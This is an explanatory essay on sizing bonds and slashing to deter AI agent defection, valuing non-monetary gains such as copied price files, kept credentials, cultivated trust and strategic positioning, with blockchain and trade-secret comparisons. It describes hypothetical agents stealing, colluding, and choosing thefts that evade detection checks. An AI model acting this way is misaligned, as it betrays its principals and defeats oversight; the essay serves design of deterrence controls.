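# Pricing non-monetary and strategic gains from an AI agent's defection

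## Bonds, profit from defection and the gains in question

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little direct supervision and can use outside tools and services. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent booking a holiday. The agent searches the web for recommendations, looks up flights and messages an airline's agent to arrange the ticket. It can search the web without anyone's permission, but it needs delegated authority to read the traveller's calendar or pay for the flight. Delegated authority is the power to act on someone else's behalf, within limits that person sets.

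An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its operator is the person or firm that runs it. A company that runs its own purchasing software is both. If it hires the service from a vendor instead, the vendor is the operator, and the company and the vendor may want different things.

Much recent engineering work concerns how to write down an agent's limits. Agents often log in as the user, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation because the service cannot tell the two apart. Under explicit delegation, the access token (the digital pass that the service checks) names both the user and the agent. Spending controls come on top of that. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate for the contents of a particular transaction, and proposes also checking every action against a per-transaction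 limit and a running total. In a worked example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner gives a trading bot capped trading rights for 30 days, and any trade above $10,000 must go through a challenge window.

Limits like these reduce the damage an agent can do, but an agent can still misbehave within them. Defection here means an agent's deliberate breach, for some gain, of the task or rules it was entrusted with. A bond, also called collateral, a stake or a deposit, is money or tokens that someone, usually the operator, posts in advance and forfeits if the other side proves defection. Slashing is the forfeiture of all or part of the bond.

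*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard for agents' work, the Agentic Risk Standard, and lists building contractors' performance bonds and traders' margin among its precedents. In the paper's running example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An underwriter, a third party that takes on the risk for a fee, charges a premium of $0.20 and asks the agent's provider for a $1 bond. The provider posts the bond, the user's $10 is sent, and an evaluator then checks the receipt. If the evaluator finds a problem such as an unauthorized transfer, the provider can lose the bond and the underwriter reimburses the user up to an agreed limit.

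That bond is far too small to deter theft on its own, because an agent that ran off with the $10 would forfeit only $1. Its purpose is partly compensation, since it offsets what the underwriter pays out, and a bond too small to deter theft can still do that. The discussion below concerns deterrence.

Bonds for AI agents are still mostly proposals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes a user whose agent loses $10,000 on an unauthorized leveraged bet, and notes that nobody currently has to pay the money back. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), decentralized systems have so far mostly managed payments between agents, and using crypto-economic penalties to control what agents do remains a research direction.

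### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can gain G by defecting, and keeps G whatever happens next. Its operator has posted a bond S. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that somebody finds the defection, proves it and actually slashes the bond. (A theft that everyone suspects and nobody can prove does not count towards p.) Compared with honest work, defection then has an expected payoff of

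G − pS.

Defection is unprofitable when the probability of detection p times the bond S exceeds the gain G, so the bond must be larger than G/p. The less likely detection is, the larger the bond has to be. It must be more than twice the gain at p = 0.5 and more than ten times the gain at p = 0.1.

Labour economists reached the same formula decades ago. In the model of Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, a worker posts a bond b and can then shirk, which saves effort worth 1. With probability p the employer catches the shirker, who loses both the bond and the wage w and takes another job at the going wage r. The worker prefers honest work if

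w + b ≥ 1 + (1 − p)(w + b) + pr.

If the firm pays the going wage (w = r), the wage terms cancel, leaving b ≥ 1/p. The shirker keeps the benefit of the saved effort even when caught, just as the agent above keeps G.

Taken literally, the model implies that a firm should hardly monitor at all, because it could keep p tiny and demand an enormous bond instead. Dickens and colleagues point out that real firms don't do this, and that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors. They consider several reasons why bonds stay small. Workers may lack the cash. An employer who holds a large bond also has a motive to accuse an honest worker of theft and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to charity does not solve this, because the employer can still use the threat to get longer hours or lower pay. They give most weight to two other reasons, the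 legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh schemes do to morale.

Morale is presumably not much of an issue with software, but locked-up cash and self-interested judges are. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that weighs a one-shot theft against its reputation and its bond. In this model, a larger bond makes theft less attractive but can also make honest operation more expensive. A principal therefore can't avoid estimating G by requiring a very large bond. A principal who overestimates G pays more for the service or gets no offers.

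*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) gives a simpler-looking version of the condition for blockchains. It defines the cost of corruption as the least an attacker must lose or spend to carry out an attack, and profit from corruption as the most an attacker can extract by it. A system is economically safe when the cost exceeds the profit. The comparison omits p, which is reasonable for the faults the paper considers, because when a validator (one of the computers that confirm a blockchain's transactions) signs two conflicting records, software can prove it and identify the culprit. Few of the ways a purchasing agent might cheat leave such strong proof, so for agents the expected loss pS has to replace the cost of corruption. Profit from corruption carries over directly and is called profit from defection here. G in the condition must be this maximum, because a bond that deters only less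 profitable thefts still leaves the agent a reason to commit the most profitable one.

Three assumptions in the condition deserve a closer look.

The defector keeps G even when caught. If it had to return G whenever the theft was proven, it would keep G only with probability 1 − p, and the bond would need to exceed only (1 − p)G/p. Recovery is sometimes realistic for money, since a bank may be able to reverse a transfer, but not for anything the agent has learned.

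The bond is all that the defector stands to lose. Gatta and colleagues add the future business that a good reputation brings, which would allow a smaller bond. But they also show that reputation becomes a weak deterrent when an agent can easily start again under a new identity, so a cautious principal would leave reputation out of the calculation.

A bond deters defection only if whoever decides to defect minds losing money. The bond usually belongs to the operator, but the decision may be the software's, so the threat works only through the operator's control over the agent or the weight the agent gives to the loss. An agent that does not care about money falls outside the condition. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) relies on the operator's control. In its design, every agent traces back to a responsible human who bears the sanctions, so the owner has a reason to keep the agent in line.

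### A purchasing agent

In an example with invented figures, a manufacturer hires a purchasing agent from an outside vendor to order parts and pay suppliers. The agent can move at most $200,000 before the manufacturer's accountants reconcile the books and would notice a missing payment. The chance that they find a theft, prove it and slash the vendor's bond is 0.8. With G = $200,000 and p = 0.8, the bond must exceed $250,000 to deter theft, because at exactly $250,000 the expected loss is $200,000 and the agent breaks even by stealing.

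The $200,000 is a ledger-based bound, meaning an upper limit on profit from defection computed from recorded, transferable assets. It is a reasonable figure because anyone can check it against the payment limits, and published formulas for agents' bonds start from similar quantities.

It also leaves out most of what else the agent could take away with it.

- It could copy the manufacturer's price file, which lists the terms each supplier has agreed to. Copying leaves the original where it was, so no account shows anything missing.
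- It could keep a credential, such as the login to a supplier's ordering system, after the job that required it has ended. The books record payments, and holding on to a password involves none.
- It could win a manager's trust, to the point where she approves its recommendations without reading them. No transaction creates that habit, and no account has a line for it.
- It could work its way into a place from which to make a larger move, for instance a role in next year's main supply contract. Books list what has already happened, and this has not happened yet.

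None of these gains needs to be worth much to make defection profitable. Suppose the vendor posts a bond of $260,000, a little more than the minimum. The expected loss is then $208,000, which exceeds the $200,000 gain by $8,000, so an agent that values the price file at $9,000 profits by taking both the money and the file. Every extra dollar of gain requires another $1.25 of bond, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.

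The published schemes give some attention to non-monetary assets. Hua and colleagues observe that users hand agents credentials, datasets and operational permissions as well as funds before anyone can check the work, which makes the total possible loss hard to bound in advance. They then restrict their loss model to monetary assets, with a footnote saying that extending it to others is "straightforward but is highly context-dependent and personalized." The extension is less straightforward than the footnote suggests, because a general standard cannot set one figure for a dataset whose value depends on the context and on who holds it.

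### Three values for one stolen file

Part of the difficulty is that "what the price file is worth" has at least three meanings.

The file's market price is what a buyer would pay for it. Suppose a broker in stolen business data would offer $15,000. Its use value is what the defector can gain by using it. The vendor in the example also buys parts for a rival manufacturer and keeps a share of whatever it saves there. With the file, it would know what terms each supplier would accept, and it expects to earn $90,000 from that knowledge. The victim's loss is what the manufacturer loses because the file was taken. If suppliers learn that their confidential terms have leaked, they may withdraw their discounts, which would cost the manufacturer $300,000 over the year.

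Each figure leads to a different bond once it joins the $200,000 in cash:

| Value put on the file | Amount | Total gain or loss | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $15,000 | $215,000 | $268,750 |
| Use value | $90,000 | $290,000 | $362,500 |
| Victim's loss | $300,000 | $500,000 | $625,000 |

For other things, the taker's gain can be smaller or larger than the owner's loss. Dickens and colleagues mention workers who steal supplies and then spend considerable resources selling them, which makes the goods worth less to the thief than their price. The gap is widest in their example of the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, where the operators could not stop staff from sleeping in the control room. The plant had to close, and its owners were spending about $14 million a month on replacement power. The staff gained some sleep, which has no market price. The gain can also exceed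 the loss when the taker has a profitable use for something its owner had left unused.

American courts face the same split in trade secret cases. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Monetary Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2022) lists three core kinds of damages: the owner's actual loss, the taker's unjust enrichment and, in many cases, a royalty. These correspond roughly to victim's loss, use value and market price. The federal statute (text on GovInfo) lets a court award the owner's actual loss plus any enrichment not already counted in that loss, so the law treats the two as distinct amounts that may overlap. Whoever sets a bond has to choose the amount before any defection, whereas courts set damages afterward, with some evidence of what the taker did with the secret.

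Deterrence depends on use value because the defector is the one choosing whether to defect. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, start from the rule that a person commits a harmful act if and only if his own gain exceeds the liability he expects. The victim's loss affects that comparison only insofar as it sets the liability. The market price matters only because the defector could sell. Use value cannot be lower than what a sale would bring in, net of the trouble and risk of selling, but it can be much higher. With a bond of $268,750, sized from the broker's offer, the purchasing agent's expected loss is $215,000 against a gain of $290,000, so it makes $75,000 by defecting.

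Polinsky and Shavell also show that liability based on the wrongdoer's gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. If an act brings him $1,000 and the court charges him $950, he still profits by $50 and so commits the act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. In their numerical example, gains and harms are both spread evenly between $1 and $100, and each is measured with an error of at most a dollar. These errors reduce social welfare by 32% when liability is based on gain, and by less than 1% when it is based on harm. They conclude that courts should generally charge wrongdoers for the harm.

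A bond could also be sized from what the principal would lose, since nobody can observe the agent's gain. This works in the example because the victim's loss happens to exceed the use value, so $625,000 is more than enough. When the gain is larger than the harm, Polinsky and Shavell are content for the act to go ahead because society benefits on balance, but a principal who has been robbed will not accept that reasoning. Some of the gains on the list also involve hardly any loss to measure. For example, the manufacturer loses nothing from the kept login until somebody uses it.

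## What a ledger-based bound on profit assumes

The purchasing agent's payment limits capped what it could steal at $200,000. A public blockchain has no such limits, so checking whether its bonds are large enough means working out from its records how much an attacker could take. Deb and colleagues do this for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.

The analysis starts from a very broad definition of profit. It includes rewards the attacked protocol pays out, anything the attacker takes from applications running on the blockchain, and winnings in outside markets, such as from a bet that prices will swing once news of the attack gets out. The calculation that follows covers much less.

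### From every asset to a few transactions

In June 2023 Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets, and its validators had posted about $33 billion in bonds. In the paper's model an attacker needs a third of the bonded money to break the system, so it risks losing about $11 billion. If the attacker could gain the whole $410 billion, Ethereum would be insecure, because an attack could earn far more than it risked.

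An attacker can't write itself a bigger balance, because the other validators check every block and would reject any block that did so. It can, however, sign two conflicting histories, one in which it sends ether (Ethereum's currency) to an exchange and collects dollars, and one in which the ether never leaves its account. If users settle on the second history, the attacker has both the ether and the dollars.

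The trick works only for a short time, because once one history has gone unchallenged for long enough, users can agree that it came first and ignore any later rival. Deb and colleagues call this interval the reversion period, and only the transactions within one such period are at risk.

Most of those are harmless too. If two people swap tokens on the same blockchain and the swap disappears from the record, each gets the original token back. The attacker profits only from hybrid transactions, in which half of the deal happens outside that blockchain and isn't undone when its ledger is rewritten. One example is the trade with the exchange that paid out dollars. Another is a transfer through a bridge, a service that takes in tokens on one blockchain and releases matching tokens on another.

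Exchanges and bridges that wait for the reversion period to end before they pay out are also safe. That leaves the hybrid transactions whose counterparties don't wait. If a third of all the bonds is worth more than the total value of those transactions over the busiest reversion period, the blockchain meets the condition for economic safety.

Deb and colleagues' broad definition of profit includes outside bets, but their final sum counts only the face value of transactions. It leaves out those bets, any rewards from the protocol, and most of what an attacker might take from applications. They also exclude attacks that halt the blockchain or censor its users, partly because nobody can prove who carried them out. Their sum is therefore an upper limit on what double-spending can bring in, which is narrower than profit as they define it.

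Hybrid transactions and the copying of the purchasing agent's price file are both dangerous because something leaves the ledger that a later correction can't bring back. A hybrid transaction leaves a record with an amount on it, since the exchange pays out roughly what it appears to have received. Copying a file creates no entry, so a ledger-based bound would value the theft at zero.

### AgentCity's multiplier

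AgentCity, the design in which every agent traces back to a responsible human, applies the deterrence condition to AI agents directly. Its April 2026 paper gives this formula for the smallest sufficient bond:

bond = profit from defection / (detection probability × slashing rate)

The slashing rate is in the denominator because an agent that is caught loses only part of its bond. With a detection probability of 0.805 and a slashing rate of 0.33, the denominator is about 0.266, so the required bond is about 3.8 times the profit. If a caught agent lost its whole bond, 1.24 times the profit would be enough.

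The 0.805 is a calculated figure. AgentCity has three agents carry out the same task, and accepts a result when two of them agree. The designers assume that each agent has a 12% chance of colluding with the defector, and that each honest one has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. The sum then runs as follows:

| Colluding agents | Chance of this case | Chance of detection | Product |
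|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.681 | 0.875 | 0.596 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.750 | 0.209 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.805 |

These chances of detection look too high, because they count a manipulation as detected if a single honest agent notices it, even though the other two votes would be enough to approve the result. If two agents had to notice, the total chance of detection would fall to about 0.41 and the multiplier would rise to about 7.4. The designers do consider that agents built on the same language model tend to miss the same things. In their worst case, the honest agents' judgments are perfectly correlated, detection falls to 0.48, and the bond for a $100,000 profit rises from about $376,000 to about $631,000.

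The profit term gets much less attention. Agents in AgentCity work on missions, which are projects divided into tasks. The designers take a mission's economic value as given and multiply it by the share an agent could capture by subverting one task. They set this share at 100% for high-risk tasks, 25% for medium-risk tasks and 7.5% for low-risk tasks. For a $100,000 mission, the bonds are about $376,000, $94,000 and $28,000.

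The 100% figure is presented as the worst case, but it covers only gains that come out of the mission's own value. If an agent sent to buy $100,000 worth of parts also gets to read a price file that its operator could use to earn $90,000, the mission is still valued at $100,000.

They also recommend tripling the bond, mainly to allow for error in the detection estimate. A tripled bond would deter gains of up to $300,000, which would be enough to cover the price file as well if copying the file were as easy to detect as manipulating a result. It probably isn't, because copying changes nothing in the work that the agent hands over, so the three agents who compare results would find no discrepancy.

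Locking up a $376,000 bond for one day also costs the operator about $103 if the money would otherwise earn 10% a year. The designers concede that this may leave high-risk work to well-funded operators.

None of this has been properly tested yet. The paper preregisters 25 hypotheses but reports no results for them because the main experiments were still running. The completed pilot studies involved five agents and checked only that the setup was workable. A later experiment is meant to test the larger bonds. The smallest bond in the prototype is worth about $0.38 and deters gains of up to about ten cents, and the designers acknowledge that bonds this small offer no real protection.

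### Five premises

A bond sized from a ledger covers everything an agent could gain only if all of the following hold:

1. Every gain passes through recorded assets.
2. The value of each gain is fixed when the defection occurs.
3. Gains add up, so that the value of several together is the sum of their separate values.
4. The largest gain is finite, and whoever sets the bond knows it.
5. Whoever decides to defect weighs the gain and the loss in money.

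**Recorded assets.** The bound has to assume that gains pass through assets that the person setting the bond can see and limit. A record in someone else's ledger isn't enough. Suppose the purchasing agent learns that the manufacturer is about to cancel a large order from a listed supplier, and the agent's operator bets against the supplier's shares before the news comes out. A broker records the bet, but the manufacturer's books show no loss, and the agent's $200,000 payment limit doesn't restrict how much the operator can win. The assumption fails for outside bets like this one, and also when the vendor uses the price file to buy more cheaply for the rival manufacturer.

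A ledger-based bound assumes that the value of what the agent takes is fixed. This is roughly right for stolen dollars. But a login that the agent keeps may be worth nothing today and a good deal next year, when the account behind it handles larger orders, and the bond has to be a specific sum on the day the operator posts it.

A ledger-based bound assumes that separate gains can be added up, which understates the total when items are worth more together. Suppose the price file alone is worth $90,000 to the vendor and the supplier login alone $5,000. The file goes out of date as suppliers change their terms, but a vendor with the login can keep it current, so the two together might be worth $160,000. Adding the separate values misses $65,000 of gain, which makes the bond $81,250 too small at a detection probability of 0.8. A scheme that bonds each task separately, as AgentCity does, can make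 the same mistake if an agent collects one piece in each of several low-risk tasks.

Addition can also fail when several agents defect together. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, gives a condition for k parties who tell one lie and share the gain g. If they keep the gain even when caught, each needs a bond of more than g/(kp), where p is the chance of being caught, because each gets only g/k. With a gain of $100,000, two parties and p = 0.5, each needs a bond of more than $100,000.

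The paper points out that the discount depends on the parties splitting a single gain. Two operators would have to divide cash, but each can have a complete copy of a file. If each can earn $100,000 from its copy without interfering with the other's use, each needs a bond of more than $200,000. Parties who cover for each other also lower the probability of detection, which raises the required bond further.

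**A finite, known maximum.** *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) shows how demanding this premise is. For each way of breaking the rules in each situation, it divides the temptation by the detection gap, which is roughly how visibly the breach differs from honest conduct. The largest ratio belongs to the breach that is hardest to deter, and it determines whether penalties can keep participants honest. Finding it requires listing every possible breach.

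The most profitable breach is not necessarily the hardest to deter. Deterring theft of the cash requires a bond of more than $250,000, as before. Copying the price file gains the agent only $90,000, but if the chance of proving it is 0.1, deterring it requires a bond of more than $900,000. With a bond of $260,000, the agent would leave the cash alone and copy the file, at an expected cost of $26,000.

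AgentCity acknowledges that none of its checks can detect certain manipulations of computing resources. It concludes that no finite bond deters these attacks and that other controls must address them.

Even for ordinary transactions, the maximum can be hard to know. Only the exchange knows which payouts it made before the reversion period ended, and Deb and colleagues point out that it may hide the total to take on more risk than the bonds can support. They propose using insurance to reveal it. Exchanges and bridges would bid for cover against double-spending, and the slashed bonds would pay any claims. The amount of cover a business buys then indicates how much it has at risk. Some small users won't buy any, so the design destroys part of each slashed bond instead of paying it out, and that part has to exceed what an attacker could gain from the uninsured.

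Insurance works here because the exchange's loss in a double-spend is the attacker's gain. It would work less well for the purchasing agent, because the manufacturer would insure against its own loss, and that loss is weak evidence of what the vendor expects to earn.

The premise that defectors weigh money fails even in the blockchain literature. Deb and colleagues allow for a malicious attacker who accepts the loss, which is one reason they want slashed bonds to compensate the victims. Their condition for economic safety would not stop such an attacker.

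### Betting against the system

Outside bets, which dropped out of the Ethereum calculation, are central to Ford and Böhme's argument in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019). Security that rests on bonds assumes that participants are rational, meaning that they break the rules only when they profit from it. The alternative is to protect the system against what computer scientists call Byzantine participants, who may do anything, including things that ruin them. Ford and Böhme argue that in an open system the two assumptions are equivalent.

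They make three assumptions:

1. The system is open. Anyone can join under a weak identity, such as an anonymous cryptographic key, perhaps for a modest fee. Police and courts therefore can't be relied on to find an attacker.
2. The system does not control most of the world's economic power, so somebody outside it can raise, at least for a while, as much money as it contains.
3. The system depends on its view of how people behave. There is some course of action that its designers expect nobody to take, and that would break the system or noticeably raise the chance of its breaking.

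The attacker joins the system and behaves well until it is in position, using outside money to pay for any bond. Meanwhile, on a separate market, it gradually sells the system's tokens short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. When it then defects, the system visibly fails, the token's price drops, and the attacker profits from its short position.

Suppose an attacker is certain to forfeit a $1 million bond, and the attack cuts the token's price by 40%. If the attacker has sold $5 million of tokens short, the short position makes $2 million, leaving a profit of $1 million after the lost bond. The system's designers could wipe out that profit by doubling the bond to $2 million. But if the market is deep enough, the attacker can double the short position to $10 million, make $4 million on it and net $2 million.

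Inside the system, this attacker has lost a bond and gained nothing. The attack doesn't have to succeed every time, because the attacker knows that failure has become more likely and the people on the other side of the bet don't. Ford and Böhme compare the attacker to investors in credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against bad debts, who contributed to the 2007–2008 financial crisis and also profited from it.

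A short position or a bribe can undermine the common defence that large holders of a token won't attack because they would destroy the value of their own holdings. In the bribe that Deb and colleagues describe, the briber promises each validator a little more than its normal reward if the attack fails, and a tiny sum if it succeeds. A successful attack ruins every holder alike, so a validator saves nothing by refusing. Accepting is better whether the attack succeeds or fails, and a successful attack costs the briber almost nothing. Slashing fixes this weakness, because only those who took part lose their bonds. It does not fix the weakness that Ford and Böhme describe, because the outside winnings can be larger than the bond.

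Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough and informal sketch, and they supply some of the best replies to it themselves.

One reply is to identify the participants and restrict who can join. In a closed group whose members have signed contracts with each other, the threat of a lawsuit for very large damages may keep everyone honest. Verified citizens using a national digital currency would have to worry about the police. Ford and Böhme accept that their argument may not apply in either case.

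Many AI agents used in business are in this position. The manufacturer knows its vendor, has a contract with it and can sue. Much of the deterrence then comes from the possibility of a lawsuit, which can recover gains that the bond is too small to cover. But a lawsuit needs evidence of the outside gain and its connection to the agent's conduct, which may be hard to find if the vendor quietly used a price file in negotiations for another client.

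The reply isn't available in an open marketplace where agents trade under bare cryptographic keys. A permanent identifier for each agent doesn't help much unless it leads to a person or firm with something to lose. AgentCity tries to provide that link through its chain of ownership, but acknowledges that an owner who accepts the financial loss can keep misbehaving until somebody detects it.

Another reply is that outside bets are hard to place in practice. A short seller has to find people to take the other side and build the position slowly enough not to alarm them. Ford and Böhme think frictions such as risk aversion and other costs are probably why large systems so rarely suffer the profitable attacks that researchers have described. They expect this protection to be temporary, because markets for betting on a system grow along with the system.

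For most AI agents, this seems a good reply to the point about short selling. A medium-sized manufacturer's purchasing department has no traded tokens to short, and one bad order would hardly move the share price of a large listed firm. It is a much weaker reply to the broader point about outside interests. The vendor who also buys for a rival has an ordinary commercial use for what the agent learns, which requires neither a financial market nor someone to take the other side of a bet.

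A system could also use rewards to attract participants and then count on most of them to be honest. Ford and Böhme mention this possibility and note that the rewards then help the system grow but don't make it more secure. For an AI agent, this approach would mean trusting the software and its operator, which the bond was supposed to make unnecessary.

The third assumption is that the system depends on a particular view of how people behave. This holds wherever a bond is the only protection, but not where a technical limit makes the harmful act impossible. Ford and Böhme recommend that kind of security for systems that have to stay open. The purchasing agent's payment limit is an example, because it applies regardless of any outside stake the operator has in the outcome. Access to information can also be limited. A manufacturer that never shows the agent its price file doesn't need to know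 what the file would be worth to the vendor.

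## Stolen data

A purchasing agent needs to see prices to order parts, so most manufacturers that hire one will have to let it read the price file. They then need to estimate what a copy of the file would be worth to the vendor. The $90,000 in the earlier example was an assumption. The engineer Ronald Howard set out a way to calculate such figures using decision theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

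### The value of information

Howard's calculation compares the best that someone can do with the data and the best that the same person can do without it. Write θ for the unknown fact, a for an action, and u(a, θ) for what the action earns when θ is true. The value of learning θ is

V = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)],

where E is the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. On the left of the minus sign, the person sees θ before choosing an action. On the right, the person has to choose one action and accept whatever θ turns out to be.

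Suppose the vendor also owns a small factory and wants to bid for one of the manufacturer's contracts. The current supplier has already submitted a sealed price, which is in the price file. The vendor thinks this price is equally likely to be high or low. A normal bid would earn the factory $500,000 if the sealed price is high and nothing if it is low. An aggressive bid would win either way and earn $100,000.

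Without the file, the vendor does better to bid normally, for an expected profit of $250,000. With the file, it bids normally when the sealed price is high and aggressively when it is low, for an expected profit of ½ × $500,000 + ½ × $100,000 = $300,000. The file is therefore worth $50,000, all of it from cases in which the sealed price is low and the vendor switches to a bid that wins.

Data that changes no decision has no value in this sense. If the vendor had no factory and couldn't bid, the sealed price would be worth nothing to it unless it could sell that information.

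The file can also be worth more to a vendor with more options. Suppose the factory could instead prepare to work as the current supplier's subcontractor. That would earn $300,000 if the sealed price is low, because the current supplier would win the contract, but would waste $400,000 on preparations if the price is high. The plan loses $50,000 on average, so nobody would try it without the file. With the file, the vendor would follow the plan whenever the price is low and would expect $400,000 overall, which makes the file worth $150,000.

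The file's value also depends on how many times it can be used. If it holds sealed prices for ten such tenders, and each price is independent of the others, it is worth $500,000 to a vendor that can make either kind of bid in all ten. But if the ten prices are either all high or all low, the file is worth only $50,000, because a vendor without it can make a normal bid in the first tender and learn from the result what to do in the other nine.

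Adding each value to the $200,000 in cash, and keeping the detection probability at 0.8, gives very different bonds for the same theft:

| What the vendor can do with the file | Value of the file | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it can't bid | $0 | $250,000 |
| Bid in one tender | $50,000 | $312,500 |
| Bid in one tender or act as subcontractor | $150,000 | $437,500 |
| Bid in ten tenders with independent prices | $500,000 | $875,000 |

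At the lower detection probability of 0.1 used earlier for copying, the file for a single tender alone would require a bond of more than $500,000.

The file's value also depends on what the vendor already believes. If the vendor thought the sealed price was 90% likely to be high, the file would be worth only $10,000 for one tender, because the normal bid would nearly always be right. With two kinds of bid to choose from, the value peaks at $80,000, when the vendor puts the chance of a high price at 20% and is indifferent between them. So whoever sets the bond needs to know what the vendor could do with the data and what it already believes, and the vendor has no reason to reveal either.

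Only some files can be ranked by value without knowing who holds them. The mathematician David Blackwell showed when this is possible in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source of data is worth at least as much as another to everybody, whatever their beliefs and options, exactly when someone could produce the second source from the first by adding noise or removing detail. For example, a price file rounded to the nearest thousand dollars can never be worth more than the exact file. But nobody could reconstruct a delivery schedule from the price file, or the reverse, so some people would pay more for one and some for the other. Most pairs of business files are like this, so no single scale of value can be used to set a bond, although it is still possible to set limits on a leak's value that hold for every use.

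### How data differ from money

Recoverable money needs a smaller bond than stolen data. If a bank always recovers a stolen $50,000 once the theft is proven, a bond of just over $12,500 is enough at a detection probability of 0.8. A copied file worth $50,000 needs a bond of more than $62,500, five times as much, because the vendor can keep using the file after the theft is detected. A court can order the vendor to delete it, but verifying that no copy survives is hard, and a manager who has read the sealed price can't be made to forget it.

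The manufacturer can sometimes make the data useless instead. If it discovers the theft before the tender closes, it can ask everyone for new bids. This works for a sealed price, which matters for only a few weeks, but not for a chemical formula or a customer's medical history.

Stolen money is gone once it's spent, but the vendor can use the same file in ten tenders and then sell a copy. The gains from use and sale can't always be added together, because a buyer who bids in the same tender will spoil the vendor's advantage. A careful vendor would sell only to firms it doesn't compete with.

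The price file and the supplier login were worth more together than apart, and some files are worth nothing on their own. Suppose the price file identifies each supplier by a code number, and a second file matches the codes to names. An agent that already has the second file, perhaps from an earlier job, gains the full value of the prices by copying the price file.

A milder version appears in Howard's example, in which a firm bids for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest price. The costs are equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the rivals' lowest price anything from zero to $2 million. Learning the costs is worth about $10,000 to the firm, and learning the price about $281,000. Learning both is worth about $302,000, roughly $10,000 more than the sum of the separate values, because a firm that knows the price to beat can use its costs to decide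 whether the contract is worth winning.

An agent may even have a reason to copy encrypted files that it can't yet read. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and they worry mainly that future quantum computers will break today's encryption. Suppose an encrypted file has a 10% chance of becoming readable in ten years, and its contents would then be worth $1 million. The copy is worth $100,000 before discounting, or about $61,000 when discounted at 5% a year. A formula might still be useful after ten years, but the price file would be long out of date.

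Cases like this also weaken the other half of the deterrence condition, the chance of detection. Using stolen data often reveals the theft, as when a rival's bid comes in suspiciously close to a sealed price. If the thief leaves the data unused for years, the victim has little to notice, and the operator will want its bond back long before those years are up. A late discovery then costs the operator nothing unless the contract keeps the bond locked up or lets the principal claim against the operator afterwards.

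### What buyers pay

Information is difficult to sell, so the market price of stolen data may not set even a minimum for what the data is worth to the thief. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), by the economist Kenneth Arrow, explains that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay for it.

Stolen data is even harder to sell. The buyer can't sue if the file turns out to be fake, and the seller can go on selling copies to the buyer's competitors. Samples and a good reputation help, but buyers will still pay less than they would for something they could inspect. A low market price may therefore reflect buyers' distrust more than what a well-placed holder could do with the data.

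An underwriter setting the size of a bond for the purchasing agent has a version of Arrow's problem. The underwriter would have to read the price file to appraise it, and the manufacturer may not want to show its secrets to another outsider. Even after reading the file, the underwriter would not know the vendor's plans.

Stolen personal records can sell for far less than the money they give access to. In 2023, the website Privacy Affairs reported a price of about $110 on criminal markets for the details of a credit card with up to $5,000 available. Presumably the price is low because buyers expect banks to cancel many of the cards before anyone can use them. A thief who knew which cards still worked could therefore earn far more per card.

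A ransom gives a different kind of price for similar data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several large Australian breaches, including the 2022 theft of data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank. The hackers demanded about US$9.7 million, or a dollar per customer, and Medibank refused to pay. The amount a victim will pay depends on the harm it expects from publication, so a ransom is closer to the victim's loss than to what another buyer would offer.

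That loss can be very large. A breach at the electronic prescription service MediSecure exposed the information of about 12.9 million people and, according to Cyprus Mail, eventually forced the company into administration. A bond sized from the records' price on a criminal market would have had little connection to what MediSecure lost.

### What courts award

Courts have more practice than anyone at valuing stolen business information. They can use the owner's loss, the taker's unjust enrichment, or a reasonable royalty, which is the fee the two sides would have agreed on if the taker had asked for a licence. But the owner would often have refused to license its secrets to a competitor at any price.

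The value assigned to stolen data can depend more on the choice of measure than on the facts of the theft. In *Syntel v. TriZetto*, two technology firms fought over software tools for health insurers. In 2020 a jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million, based on what Syntel had saved by not developing the tools itself. TriZetto's lost profits were about $8.5 million, and the jury put a reasonable royalty at about $142 million. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the $285 million award, reasoning that TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and that an injunction already barred Syntel from using them further.

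Avoided development cost is useful for sizing bonds because it can set an upper limit on the gain from stolen data without any knowledge of the taker's plans. If a firm could lawfully develop or buy the same information for $20,000, in time to use it, then stealing it gains the firm at most $20,000, because the firm could have paid that amount instead. Howard's formula gives the same limit when paying for the information is included among the firm's options.

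The limit works well for data that a commercial provider also sells. It fails for the sealed price, which nobody can lawfully learn before the tender closes. It can also be much too high. A firm that would never have spent $285 million to enter a line of business hasn't saved that much by using stolen data to enter it, and a bond of that size would tie up money to deter a gain that was never available.

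### Espionage in East Germany

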